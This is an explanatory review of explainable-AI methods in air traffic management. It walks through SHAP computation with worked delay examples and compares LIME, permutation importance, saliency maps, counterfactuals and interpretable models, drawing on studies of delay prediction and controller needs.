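# Explainable AI in air traffic management: SHAP and other attribution methods in delay prediction, flow management, conflict detection and aviation safety

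## What air traffic management does and who needs its models explained

Air traffic management (ATM) is the set of services that keep aircraft a safe distance apart and match traffic to the capacity of airspace and airports. Researchers have trained machine-learning models to forecast much of what these services depend on, including how late a flight will be, whether a block of airspace will have too much traffic, whether two aircraft will come too close, and whether a flight will have an unsafe event. Most of these models are too complicated for a person to follow. Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing people how such a model behaves or why it produced a particular output. The usual method in ATM is attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it moved the output from a baseline, the average output over a reference set of cases. SHAP, the best-known attribution method,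 calculates these numbers using a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

Whether such an explanation is useful depends on who reads it, what they have to decide and how much time they have, which in ATM ranges from weeks to seconds.

### One flight, from planning to landing

The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the handbook for flow management in Europe, divides air traffic management into three parts. Airspace management plans and divides up the airspace. Flow management keeps demand within capacity, mostly before aircraft take off. Air traffic control handles moving aircraft. The manual comes from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates flow management across Europe as its Network Manager.

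An imagined flight from Lisbon to Amsterdam is due to leave its stand at 10:00 on a summer Friday. It will cross a series of sectors, blocks of airspace each with its own small team of controllers. A control centre can split a busy sector in two if it has the staff, or merge quiet ones.

Planning for that Friday starts a week or more ahead, long before the airline files a flight plan. In this first stage, which the manual calls the strategic phase, planners look for events that will upset the balance of demand and capacity, such as a military exercise or a major sporting event. Over the next six days they compare forecast traffic with expected capacity and settle on a plan for the day. On the Friday itself they adjust the plan as storms and staff shortages occur.

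The trigger for action is usually a count. Each sector has a monitoring value, an agreed number of flights entering per rolling hour, above which the parties may consider acting. The manual, however, defines an overload as occurring when a controller reports having had to handle more traffic than was safe. A system that "predicts overload" may therefore be forecasting either a count above a threshold or a person's judgement. This matters when explaining the model, because the reasons for each may differ.

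Suppose the traffic forecast for a sector over western France is well above the sector's monitoring value. The flow manager at the local control centre can look for more capacity, for instance by splitting the sector, or can send some flights by another route or at another level. If that is not enough, the flow manager can use a flow restriction, which caps the number of flights entering the sector per hour by giving flights later take-off times. (European documents call this a "regulation", but it is not a legal rule.) The flow manager is supposed to seek agreement first with the Network Manager, the airlines and others. If the talks fail, the flow manager decides whether to impose a local restriction, while the Network Manager is responsible for measures that affect several centres' airspace.

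A restriction delays flights by making them wait for slots. In Pierre's example, a four-hour restriction at 28 flights an hour creates 112 slots about two minutes apart. Software assigns flights to these slots in the order they would have reached the sector, then applies priorities meant to keep total delay down. The airline and the control tower receive a calculated take-off time two hours before the planned departure. For the Lisbon flight, they receive it at 08:00, and we assume it is 16 minutes later than the airline wanted. The flight may still get a better slot if other flights are cancelled. Airlines have to file their flight plans at least three hours ahead for this to work, according to the reference article *ATFM Regulations*, and restrictions do not apply to flights already in the air or exempt ones such as those carrying heads of state.

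Once an aircraft is moving, controllers direct it by issuing clearances, each of which permits or instructs the pilot to do something specific, such as climb to a new level or turn to a new heading. The main purpose is to preserve the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. En route, this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either is enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of that separation.

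The minimum separation between aircraft changes during a flight. In the United States, *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, generally requires 5 miles en route and allows 3 near an airport when the radar is close enough. On final approach it allows 2.5 nautical miles under a list of conditions, one being that aircraft clear the runway within 50 seconds on average. A small aircraft landing behind a heavy one needs 6 miles because of wake turbulence. A conflict detection model trained on en-route traffic therefore learns a different definition of "too close" from the one that applies near the runway.

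Two controllers commonly share a sector. The planning controller works on traffic that has not yet arrived or has only just entered. Conflict-detection tools for this role typically look 20 to 30 minutes ahead, according to the *Final Project Report* of a European project that specified them. When such a tool flags a pair of aircraft, the planning controller decides whether to act or keep monitoring them, as the reference article *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* describes. The tactical controller talks to the pilots and has minutes to act. An automatic alarm, the short-term conflict alert, backs up both controllers. SESAR JU, the partnership that runs Europe's ATM research programme, says such alarms give up to two minutes' warning and expects the controller to assess the situation and act immediately.

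After the Lisbon flight has landed, the work is less urgent. From the next day, analysts compare what planners expected with what happened. Safety analysts search recorded flights for signs of danger, and after an accident or serious incident, official investigators may spend months studying a few minutes of flight.

### The models

Three families of model come up again and again in this field.

Gradient-boosted trees are long sequences of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They work well on data that fits in a table, such as schedules, weather reports and traffic counts, and researchers use them to predict delays, landing times and the effects of flow restrictions.

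Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Researchers use them when the input is a sequence or a complicated traffic picture, for example to predict arrival times or a controller's workload. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and eXplainable AI*, which sorts the ATM literature by model and task, lists 23 works that use neural networks for prediction and 17 that use gradient boosting.

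Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a numerical reward for good results. Its main uses in ATM are resolving conflicts and easing imbalances between demand and capacity. The output is an action, so a person reviewing it wants to know why the program chose that clearance over the obvious alternative. Mehmeti (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, identifies the opacity of these models as a limit on their use in air traffic control. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), which drafts Europe's aviation safety rules, added reinforcement learning to its AI guidance only in the third issue, released for comment this year.

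### Explaining one delay prediction

Return to Lisbon at 08:30. The aircraft for the 10:00 departure is on its way in from another city, 25 minutes late, and the flight has its 16-minute slot delay. A gradient-boosted model predicts that it will reach Amsterdam 26 minutes late. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The model consists of several hundred decision trees, so nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from it. An analyst instead runs a separate method that lists how much each factor contributed. The baseline, the average prediction over last year's flights, is 9 minutes. The late inbound aircraft adds 11, the slot adds 5, the wind forecast at Amsterdam adds 2 and the time of day subtracts 1, for a total of 26 minutes. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's output produced by a second method, which leaves the model unchanged.

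The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. A delay model might be a formula that adds 3 minutes, 0.8 times the lateness of the inbound aircraft, and 0.5 times the slot delay. For this flight, that gives 3 + 20 + 8 = 31 minutes. The formula is the model, so it needs no second method to explain it and there is no risk of misdescribing it. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, so somebody has to check its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computes.

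The formula has a typical weakness. It adds the two waits even though they overlap, since the slot delay runs down while the airline waits for a late aircraft. Boosted trees can learn this kind of interaction from the data, which is a large part of their appeal. But an analyst who notices the overlap can also correct the formula by hand, say by using only the longer wait (3 + 25, or 28 minutes), and it stays readable. The accuracy given up for an interpretable model should be measured case by case.

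The list of contributions above is a local explanation, meaning it explains one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, for example that across a year of flights, how late the inbound aircraft is affects the prediction more than any other input. People easily confuse the two. The aircraft for the first departure of the morning has usually been at the stand all night, so the input that matters most globally may have nothing to do with a delay predicted for that flight. Explanations of one flight or a handful also don't show how the model behaves in general.

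### Five readers

Now give the list (11 minutes for the aircraft, 5 for the slot, and so on) to five people.

The developer who built the model will be happy with an attribution and will want thousands more, because attributions are good at exposing mistakes in the data. If the actual take-off time were the largest contributor to a prediction, the developer would know that information unavailable at prediction time had leaked into the training set. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023), a study that included air traffic control as one of its cases, concluded that existing explanation methods suit people with a deep background in machine learning whose job is to improve models. For everyone else, it found that designers have to start from what the users need.

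The certifier decides whether the system may enter service, and an explanation of one flight is too little evidence for that decision. EASA's 2024 *Concept Paper* on machine-learning applications separates explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators from explanations for the person using the system at work. The aims it sets for the first kind include finding leftover bias and showing the absence of unintended behaviour. This evidence has to cover all the conditions in which the system will run, including rare ones, so the certifier needs global explanations and a description of when they no longer hold.

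A controller has no use for the list, because controllers don't make decisions about delay minutes. Even an attribution for a conflict alert would be hard to use if it came in terms of the model's inputs. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers what they would want to see from software that proposes clearances. They wanted the software's plan and the "relevant aircraft", meaning the traffic that actually constrains the aircraft in question. In simulated exercises, this information and the traffic picture were enough for controllers to catch a mistake, with no account of the program's internals. The program had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, and the controllers objected that the difference was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing".

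Time pressure also limits how much explanation a controller can use. When a loss of separation is two minutes away, reading an explanation takes time from preventing a collision. EASA asks for concise explanations when time is critical and allows more detailed ones when workload is low. The 2023 study likewise advises giving controllers information in quiet, conflict-free periods.

Unlike a controller, a flow manager has hours to make a decision and has to convince other people. If a model predicts that the sector over western France will overfill, a useful explanation identifies the streams of traffic that fill it and shows what would happen if the centre split the sector or moved one stream elsewhere. The manager also has to be able to defend that explanation on a conference call with airlines that stand to lose from the decision. Pierre describes this joint decision-making as a process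 that must be transparent and build trust, so telling the airlines that the model gave the sector a high score would not be enough.

The airline can respond to the Lisbon delay by finding another aircraft, filing a different route, telling the Network Manager that the flight will be late, or cancelling. The list could mislead the airline because it attributes 11 minutes to the late aircraft, which suggests that a spare aircraft would save 11 minutes. The slot would still hold the flight on the ground, so if the model were run again with the aircraft on time, it might predict 19 minutes, a saving of only 7. The airline needs a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have to differ in the input for the output to change, and only for inputs it can influence, which exclude the wind. EASA's examples of people who need explanations at work include pilots, controllers and control-room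 supervisors, but not the airline's operations desk or the flow manager, although the agency leaves its list open.

The last group is accident investigators, who need explanations of past events. Official safety investigations aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, so the investigator has to establish what the system put out, in what order and on what inputs, and what its user then did. EASA wants recordings detailed enough to reconstruct that sequence and to show where cooperation between the system and its user broke down, which may mean keeping voice communications and images of the workstation. If the model has been retrained since the accident, an attribution computed on the new version would describe the wrong model. An attribution computed on the original version would explain the alert, but if the controller never saw that attribution, it would not show how the controller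 understood the alert.

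## How to compute a SHAP attribution and when to choose another method

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. Some players earn more in combination than they would separately, so no part of the money clearly belongs to any one of them. Delay predictions raise the same problem, because a late aircraft and a slot delay can interact while the model outputs a single number of minutes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley's rule to individual predictions some years before Lundberg and Lee named the method SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Lundberg and Lee also showed that several explanation methods that had looked unrelated share one form, a starting value plus one number per input.

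### The formula

The Shapley value of an input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and s is the number of inputs in S. The sum Σ runs over every possible S, including the empty set. An exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. It equals the baseline when no inputs are known and the prediction when all of them are. The second bracket is therefore the change in expected output when input i is added to the known inputs S.

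The first bracket is a weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain it by imagining that the inputs become known one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change from learning i over all possible orders.

### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts departure delay from a late inbound aircraft (A), a flow restriction (R) and the weather (W). For one flight, with invented numbers, the expected delays are:

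| Known inputs | None | A | R | W | A, R | A, W | R, W | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected delay (minutes) | 10 | 22 | 18 | 12 | 38 | 26 | 24 | 46 |

With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it holds one input and 1/3 when it holds two. The calculations are:

- A: 1/3 × (22 − 10) + 1/6 × (38 − 18) + 1/6 × (26 − 12) + 1/3 × (46 − 24) = 17
- R: 1/3 × (18 − 10) + 1/6 × (38 − 22) + 1/6 × (24 − 12) + 1/3 × (46 − 26) = 14
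- W: 1/3 × (12 − 10) + 1/6 × (26 − 22) + 1/6 × (24 − 18) + 1/3 × (46 − 38) = 5

The three values add up to 36, which is the prediction of 46 minus the baseline of 10. Writing out the six possible orders gives the same answer and makes it easier to see where the numbers come from:

| Order in which inputs become known | A adds | R adds | W adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, R, W | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| A, W, R | 12 | 20 | 4 |
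| R, A, W | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| R, W, A | 22 | 8 | 6 |
| W, A, R | 14 | 20 | 2 |
| W, R, A | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 17 | 14 | 5 |

The late aircraft (A) adds from 12 to 22 minutes, depending on what is already known. Alone, it adds 12 minutes and the restriction (R) adds 8, but together they add 28, so 8 minutes come from the combination. Shapley's rule splits those 8 minutes equally between them. The 17 minutes attributed to A are the 12 it adds alone, plus 4 from its combination with R and 1 from its combination with W. The SHAP library can report these interaction effects separately. An analyst who suspects that two causes of delay compound each other should look at them, because the plain attributions include them in each cause's total without showing them.

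As with the Lisbon flight, the calculation only compared predictions made with and without information about the aircraft, so it would be a mistake to read the 17 as the time a punctual aircraft would save. Sarpong and Commey list similar misreadings from published applied papers, such as treating an attribution as the effect of raising an input by one unit.

### What the formula guarantees

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction, as 10 + 17 + 14 + 5 = 46 does here. Missingness means that an input absent from the case being explained gets zero. Consistency means that if a retrained model responds at least as strongly to a late aircraft as the old one did, whichever other inputs are known, the attribution for the late aircraft can't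 go down.

Consistency matters in practice because faster methods fail it. The SHAP library, for example, has offered a fast approximation for trees that follows a single feature order instead of averaging over all orders. If that order were A, R, W, the explanation would be the first row of the table, with 16 minutes for the restriction and 12 for the aircraft. The full average ranks the aircraft above the restriction.

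The proof of uniqueness applies only once v(S) is given, and the analyst has to decide what "expected output when only S is known" means. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work that found four different definitions in use, all called Shapley values, which can disagree on simple examples. A reported SHAP value is therefore incomplete without the definition used.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline depends on which flights are in the reference set. The attributions explain why a flight's prediction differs from the average prediction for the whole network if the set includes every flight, or for one airport if it includes only that airport's flights.

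The SHAP values for the Lisbon flight depend on which averages its inputs are compared with. The readable formula gives 3 + 0.8 × 25 (aircraft lateness) + 0.5 × 16 (slot delay) = 31 minutes. For a linear formula, with missing inputs filled in independently of the known ones, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times its difference from its average. Suppose that across the network the average inbound aircraft is 5 minutes late and the average slot delay is 2 minutes. The baseline is then 8 minutes, and the late aircraft accounts for 16 minutes and the slot for 7. At a congested airport where the averages are 10 and 12 minutes, the baseline is 17 minutes, and the aircraft accounts for 12 and the slot for 2.

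Both explanations are correct, but they suit different people. A network analyst measuring the delay due to flow restrictions would want the 7 minutes, because the airport's own average already includes most of that delay. A supervisor at the airport would want the 2 minutes to see what is unusual about this flight.

Some methods compare the flight with a single reference case, or baseline, instead of an average. Setting every input to zero is a common default but often a poor one. In a delay model, it could represent a midnight departure at 0°C, which is a real time and temperature rather than the absence of either. Sarpong and Commey cite work on one gradient-based method in which switching between the zero baseline and the average baseline could reverse the sign of most attributions for the same model and input.

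### Filling in the missing inputs

Most models can't run with missing inputs, so computing v(S) requires values for the inputs outside S. The interventional method keeps the known inputs, those in S, copies the others from a background flight, runs the model and averages the result over many background flights. The conditional method averages only over flights that resemble this one in the known inputs, so if those inputs include a thunderstorm, the missing values come from other flights with thunderstorms.

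In one example, a restriction is in force during every storm and at no other time, and half of all flights meet one. The model uses only the restriction, predicting a delay of 25 minutes with it and 5 without. The baseline, or average prediction, is therefore 15 minutes, which leaves 10 minutes to attribute for a flight on a stormy day. The interventional method attributes all 10 to the restriction. The conditional method attributes 5 to the restriction and 5 to the storm because learning about either is equally informative, even though the weather has no effect on the model's output.

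Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP is right in general. They trained a model on loan data and let hypothetical applicants reset their most important inputs to the average, one at a time. Applicants who followed the interventional ranking lowered their predicted risk of default far more, because the conditional ranking gave some credit to inputs that the model barely used. In a second experiment, they tried to identify the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response. The conditional ranking recovered more of these genes, because it also credited informative genes that the model happened to drop.

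The interventional method suits most uses in air traffic management, because a developer looking for a mistake, or an airline that wants to know what its prediction is based on, needs an explanation of the model. Sarpong and Commey also recommend interventional values as the default for tabular data. However, the method can combine inputs that never occur together, such as a storm restriction and a clear sky. This makes explanations of correlated inputs unreliable and the explainer vulnerable to attack. The conditional method avoids those combinations but gives credit to inputs that do not affect the output, so *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice a "catch-22". The conditional method also needs an estimate of how the inputs depend on each other, which is hard to get with many inputs. The package described in *shapr* (2025)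 computes conditional values in R and Python.

For tree models, the path-dependent method is a shortcut. Where a tree splits on a missing input, the method follows both branches and weights each by the share of training flights that took it. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) distinguishes this method from those that use a fixed baseline or a background dataset. The method needs no background data, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes it as the most widely used variant. However, it can give different explanations for two trees that produce identical predictions.

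The SHAP library's default setting makes it easy to mistake one variant for another. Since version 0.47, the default for trees has been the interventional method when the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. Two teams could explain the same flight with the same model and software and get different numbers because only one of them supplied a sample of flights as background data.

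### Choosing the algorithm

Exact calculation requires v(S) for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have 8 combinations, 20 have about a million, and direct calculation is generally impractical beyond roughly 20 inputs. Fast exact methods exist only for models whose structure allows a shortcut, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists decision trees, linear models and Gaussian processes among these models.

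TreeSHAP is the standard choice for gradient-boosted trees. The number of steps it takes is proportional to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. A model of 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6 would need on the order of a million elementary steps per flight, which is quick on an ordinary computer. The running time of the interventional version also grows in proportion to the size of the background sample, and the library's documentation suggests a sample of 100 to 1,000 flights.

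These tree algorithms have changed considerably since 2025. Wettenstein and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value as an average over p, the probability that each of the other inputs is known. In the worked example, learning A adds an average of 12 + 10p minutes, which ranges from 12 if no other input is known to 22 if all are. Averaging this over p from 0 to 1 gives 17, the Shapley value. The expression is more complicated for a large tree, but the researchers found that evaluating it at eight fixed values of p was enough to reach the limit of the computer's precision. In their tests, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and 3.80 to 58.11 times as fast for interactions between pairs of inputs.

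XGBoost, a widely used library for gradient-boosted trees, adopted the new algorithm in June, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. The SHAP library uses XGBoost's own code for path-dependent calculations on XGBoost models, so many analysts will get the faster version without changing their code. For very deep trees, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports speeds 15 to 30 times those of SHAP and an earlier accelerated version on text-classification models up to 100 levels deep. Delay models are usually much shallower, and TreeSHAP was seldom slow for them anyway, so the faster algorithms are more likely to help by making interactions fast enough to compute routinely.

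KernelSHAP works with any model, because all it has to do is run it. It picks combinations of known inputs, fills in the rest from background flights, records the outputs and fits an additive formula to them by weighted regression. A combination of s inputs out of n gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten inputs, a combination of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a combination of five. The weights are infinite when nothing or everything is known, which forces the formula to match the baseline and the prediction exactly. If the regression covers every combination, it returns the Shapley values.

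In the worked example, the fitted formula starts at 10 minutes and adds 17 if A is known, 14 if R is known and 5 if W is known. It is exact when nothing is known (10 minutes) and when everything is known (46 minutes), but it is off by 3 to 6 minutes in each of the six cases in between. Local accuracy guarantees only that the attributions add up to the full prediction, and an additive formula can't reproduce interactions between features.

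KernelSHAP is slow. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so the software has to sample them. If it samples 2,000 and fills in the missing inputs of each from 100 background flights, one explanation takes 200,000 runs of the model, or 20 seconds at a tenth of a millisecond each. That is fast enough for a review the next day but too slow for a conflict alert. The numbers also vary slightly between calculations because of the sampling, so the analyst should repeat the calculation and report the spread.

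Recent work has mostly focused on getting more accuracy from each sample. One simple improvement, used in the *shapr* package, is to pair each combination with its complement, the set of all other inputs. Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) solves the same regression but chooses combinations by a different rule. *RelShap* (2026) allocates samples by combination size, with a mathematical guarantee of accuracy. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) presents a method that fits a model to the sampled outputs and uses its predictions to adjust the estimates.

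Neural networks allow a third approach, because software can calculate the slope of the output with respect to every input at once. Integrated Gradients draws a straight line from a reference case to the actual one, averages the slope for each input along that line, and multiplies it by the difference between the input's actual and reference values. The results add up to the difference between the two predictions. The averaging typically takes 20 to 300 steps along the line. GradientSHAP repeats the calculation from many reference flights, and Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the network's layers. Both are quick but only approximate SHAP values, so for a small network with few inputs, it is worth first comparing their results with KernelSHAP's on a handful of flights.

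With any SHAP algorithm, the analyst also has to know which model output it explains. A model that predicts whether a flight will be more than 15 minutes late produces a probability, but for XGBoost classifiers the SHAP library by default explains the log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up its trees' outputs. An attribution of +1 on that scale raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 5% only to about 13%, so it is wrong to report these attributions to an airline as percentage points. The library can explain probabilities directly, but for tree models it supports this only with the interventional method.

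### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also fits a simple formula to a complicated model, but only near one case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then selects a small number of inputs and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from them, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation.

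In one example from the LIME paper, a text classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. LIME is still useful for this kind of debugging. A developer whose model has hundreds of inputs may prefer to see the five that matter most rather than a complete list. Even in 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples.

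LIME's coefficients depend on how the analyst chooses to measure distance and how quickly the weights fall with it. The contributions also don't have to add up to the prediction. And a linear formula may fit the model badly. Suppose a delay model uses the longer of two waits, one for the aircraft and one for the slot, and the two are equal for a particular flight. Extending either wait adds delay, but shortening only one saves nothing, and a linear formula can't describe both effects. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure how well the formula fits the altered copies, and an analyst should report that figure with the explanation. For tree models, where exact SHAP values are quick to compute, I see little reason to prefer LIME.

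### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global method that measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each input, rather than explaining the model's outputs. The analyst takes a set of past flights, shuffles one input's values among them, and checks how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling the lateness of the inbound aircraft raises the average error from 8 minutes to 13, the importance of that input is 5 minutes.

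People often rank a model's inputs by averaging the size of each input's SHAP values over many flights. This ranking can differ from one based on permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions get when an input is shuffled. If a model has learned a spurious pattern from the day of the week, the day will affect its predictions and get large SHAP values, but shuffling it may not make the predictions any worse. Permutation importance suits a developer deciding which data feeds are worth paying for, since it needs only the model and recorded outcomes. SAGE, a related method that Sarpong and Commey describe, divides up the model's accuracy using Shapley's rule, but takes more computation.

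### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows the slope of the output with respect to each input, usually as colours laid over the input itself. It suits neural networks that read a radar picture or a recorded trajectory, where there may be too many input values (thousands) for a readable table of attributions. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network.

The slope can mislead because it describes only very small changes. If a network already puts the probability of a sector overload at 99.9%, adding or removing one flight hardly changes the output. The slope is then close to zero for every flight, even though the flights together caused the overload. Integrated Gradients was designed for this situation and also counts the slopes between the reference case and the actual case.

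Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, compared five explanation methods on a network that predicts how long an aircraft engine will keep working. Each input had 3,200 values (20 signals at 160 points in time). SHAP and LIME could not handle so many separately, so the researchers had to group neighbouring time points into segments and choose what to replace a segment with (zeros, ones, its own average or random noise). Saliency maps and Grad-CAM needed neither step. Grad-CAM, which uses slopes at an inner layer of the network to highlight whole regions of the input, was the most robust of the five. The study tested only one network and one kind of data, but the grouping problem would also arise with trajectories.

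### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells them they would have received it with an income of £45,000.

To find one, a program searches for altered inputs x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

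λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the desired output, x is the original input and d measures the distance between x and x′. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the desired output.

For example, the airline might want to lower the readable formula's prediction for the Lisbon flight from 31 minutes to 15. Cutting the inbound aircraft's lateness from 25 minutes to 5 would do it, as would removing the slot delay and cutting the lateness to 15 minutes. Removing the slot delay alone would only lower the prediction to 23 minutes.

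The closest counterfactual is not always the most useful, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different ones and considering which inputs can actually change. Their definition also holds all other inputs constant, but in practice a different aircraft might mean a different crew or a new slot. A counterfactual therefore reliably describes how the model's prediction would change, but making the same change at the airport may not have the predicted effect.

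### Interpretable models

With an interpretable model, such as a linear formula, a short decision tree or a sum of simple curves, the analyst does not have to choose a baseline or a way to fill in missing inputs. An interpretable model is the better choice when there are few inputs, when someone has to defend every prediction, or when a more complicated model is only slightly more accurate.

SHAP values can also help to build a simpler model. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used medical records from 245,614 patients to predict falls. They trained a complicated model and looked in its SHAP values for patterns that a standard statistical formula was missing. They used these patterns to choose which inputs to drop, which to fit with a curve instead of a straight line, and which pairs to treat as interacting.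 With those changes, the formula's score for ranking patients by risk (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.805 to 0.815, compared with 0.820 for the complicated model.

An analyst could use the same procedure to find the overlap that the Lisbon formula missed, but the procedure has to stop before the formula has too many interactions to follow. The improved medical formula contains 221, and I doubt anyone could follow a prediction through it, even though each interaction can be inspected.

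## Explaining delay predictions

A delay model predicts when a flight will leave its stand, take off or land. Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions*, studied about two million flights within Europe and found that most of the error in arrival forecasts came from not knowing when the aircraft would take off. Forecasts for flights already in the air are fairly accurate, so there is more to gain from predicting departures.

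### The prediction and its inputs

The prediction horizon, or how far in advance a delay is predicted, determines what data the model can use. A day or more ahead, only schedules and past records are available, which Dalmau, De Falco and colleagues (2023) used for Geneva airport in *Probabilistic Pre-tactical Arrival and Departure Flight Delay Prediction with Quantile Regression*. Predictions this early are weak. In *Pre-Tactical Flight-Delay and Turnaround Forecasting with Synthetic Aviation Data* (2025), models of arrival delay rarely accounted for more than 30% of the variation between flights. SHAP values explain only the prediction, so if the model predicts a delay of 12 minutes and the flight arrives 40 minutes late, they don't explain the other 28 minutes.

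Once the airline has filed a flight plan, the model can also use the aircraft's location and current delay. The usual inputs at this stage are the available turnaround time (the planned departure time minus the expected arrival time of the aircraft's previous flight), the departure and arrival airports, the airline, the aircraft type, the hour, weekday and month, and the weather.

Late inbound aircraft dominate these predictions because a late arrival can delay the aircraft's next departure. Suppose an aircraft needs 40 minutes on the ground and the schedule allows 55. If it arrives 10 minutes late, the next flight can still leave on time. If it arrives 35 minutes late, the next flight leaves 20 minutes late, and some of that delay may carry over to the flight after it. Airlines call this reactionary delay.

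In *FlightSense* (Aditi J., 2026), a gradient-boosted model trained on schedule data for 7.07 million US flights had an AUC of 0.732. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a delayed flight a higher score than a punctual one, so 0.5 is chance.) Adding 11 inputs about the aircraft's earlier flights and its turnaround raised the AUC to 0.875. One of those inputs is the previous flight's arrival delay, which nobody knows for certain until that flight has landed, so a model making predictions several hours ahead has to use a forecast of it.

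### What the explanations show

In *Improving the Predictability of Take-off Times with Machine Learning*, Dalmau, Ballerini and other EUROCONTROL researchers predicted take-off times an hour before the planned departure from the stand, with about 30% less error than the existing estimates. The 2025 EUROCONTROL system combines three gradient-boosted models. One, Knock-on, predicts reactionary delay for flights that have no flow restriction. The researchers trained it on flights from January 2022 to February 2023 and tested it on the following four months. Its average error in predicting when flights left their stands was 6.6 minutes, compared with 10.3 for EUROCONTROL's operational system.

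Much of that improvement arises because the operational system does not account for the minimum time an aircraft needs on the ground. It can therefore show an aircraft landing just before it is due to leave again. Knock-on learns the minimum from past flights. Knock-on's SHAP values fit this explanation, since available turnaround time has the largest average effect, followed by the departure airport, the airline and the aircraft type.

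No weather input ranked in Knock-on's top ten. Dalmau and colleagues point out that the weather is usually good, so it matters little on average. For example, if a thunderstorm input added 40 minutes to the predicted delay of one flight in 100, the average size of its SHAP values would be about 0.8 minutes, and it would rank below an input that moved every prediction by one minute. For an airport supervisor on a stormy afternoon, the explanations for that afternoon's flights are therefore more useful than the annual ranking.

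The system also passes predictions from each of an aircraft's flights to the next, so the predicted arrival of one flight sets the turnaround time available before the following one. If Knock-on attributes 15 minutes of delay to a short turnaround, the reader has to look at the previous flight to find out why it was short. A flow restriction that delayed the aircraft's first departure of the day won't appear by name in the explanation for its fourth.

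The choice of inputs can also hide a factor when one input is itself an estimate based on that factor. *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025) describes a two-stage model with an AUC of 0.898. The first stage estimates whether a flight will absorb its aircraft's earlier delay during the turnaround, and the second uses that estimate to predict the departure delay. Previous delay and turnaround time are the most important inputs to the first stage. In the second, the absorption estimate is about ten times as important as any other input. Someone who saw only the second ranking might conclude that previous delay hardly matters, even though the absorption estimate depends heavily on it.

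Beltman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically forecasting airline departure delay probability distributions for individual flights*, designed their model to help airline dispatchers decide how much fuel a flight will carry, a decision made about 90 minutes before departure. A late flight can make up time by flying faster, but only if it has enough fuel, and unnecessary fuel adds weight and increases consumption. The researchers used data on 286,000 flights by one airline from its hub between 2020 and 2023, and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For predictions made 90 minutes before departure, the average error was 8.46 minutes, and the actual delay fell within the predicted range for 76% of flights. Dispatchers receive both the range and the main factors behind each prediction.

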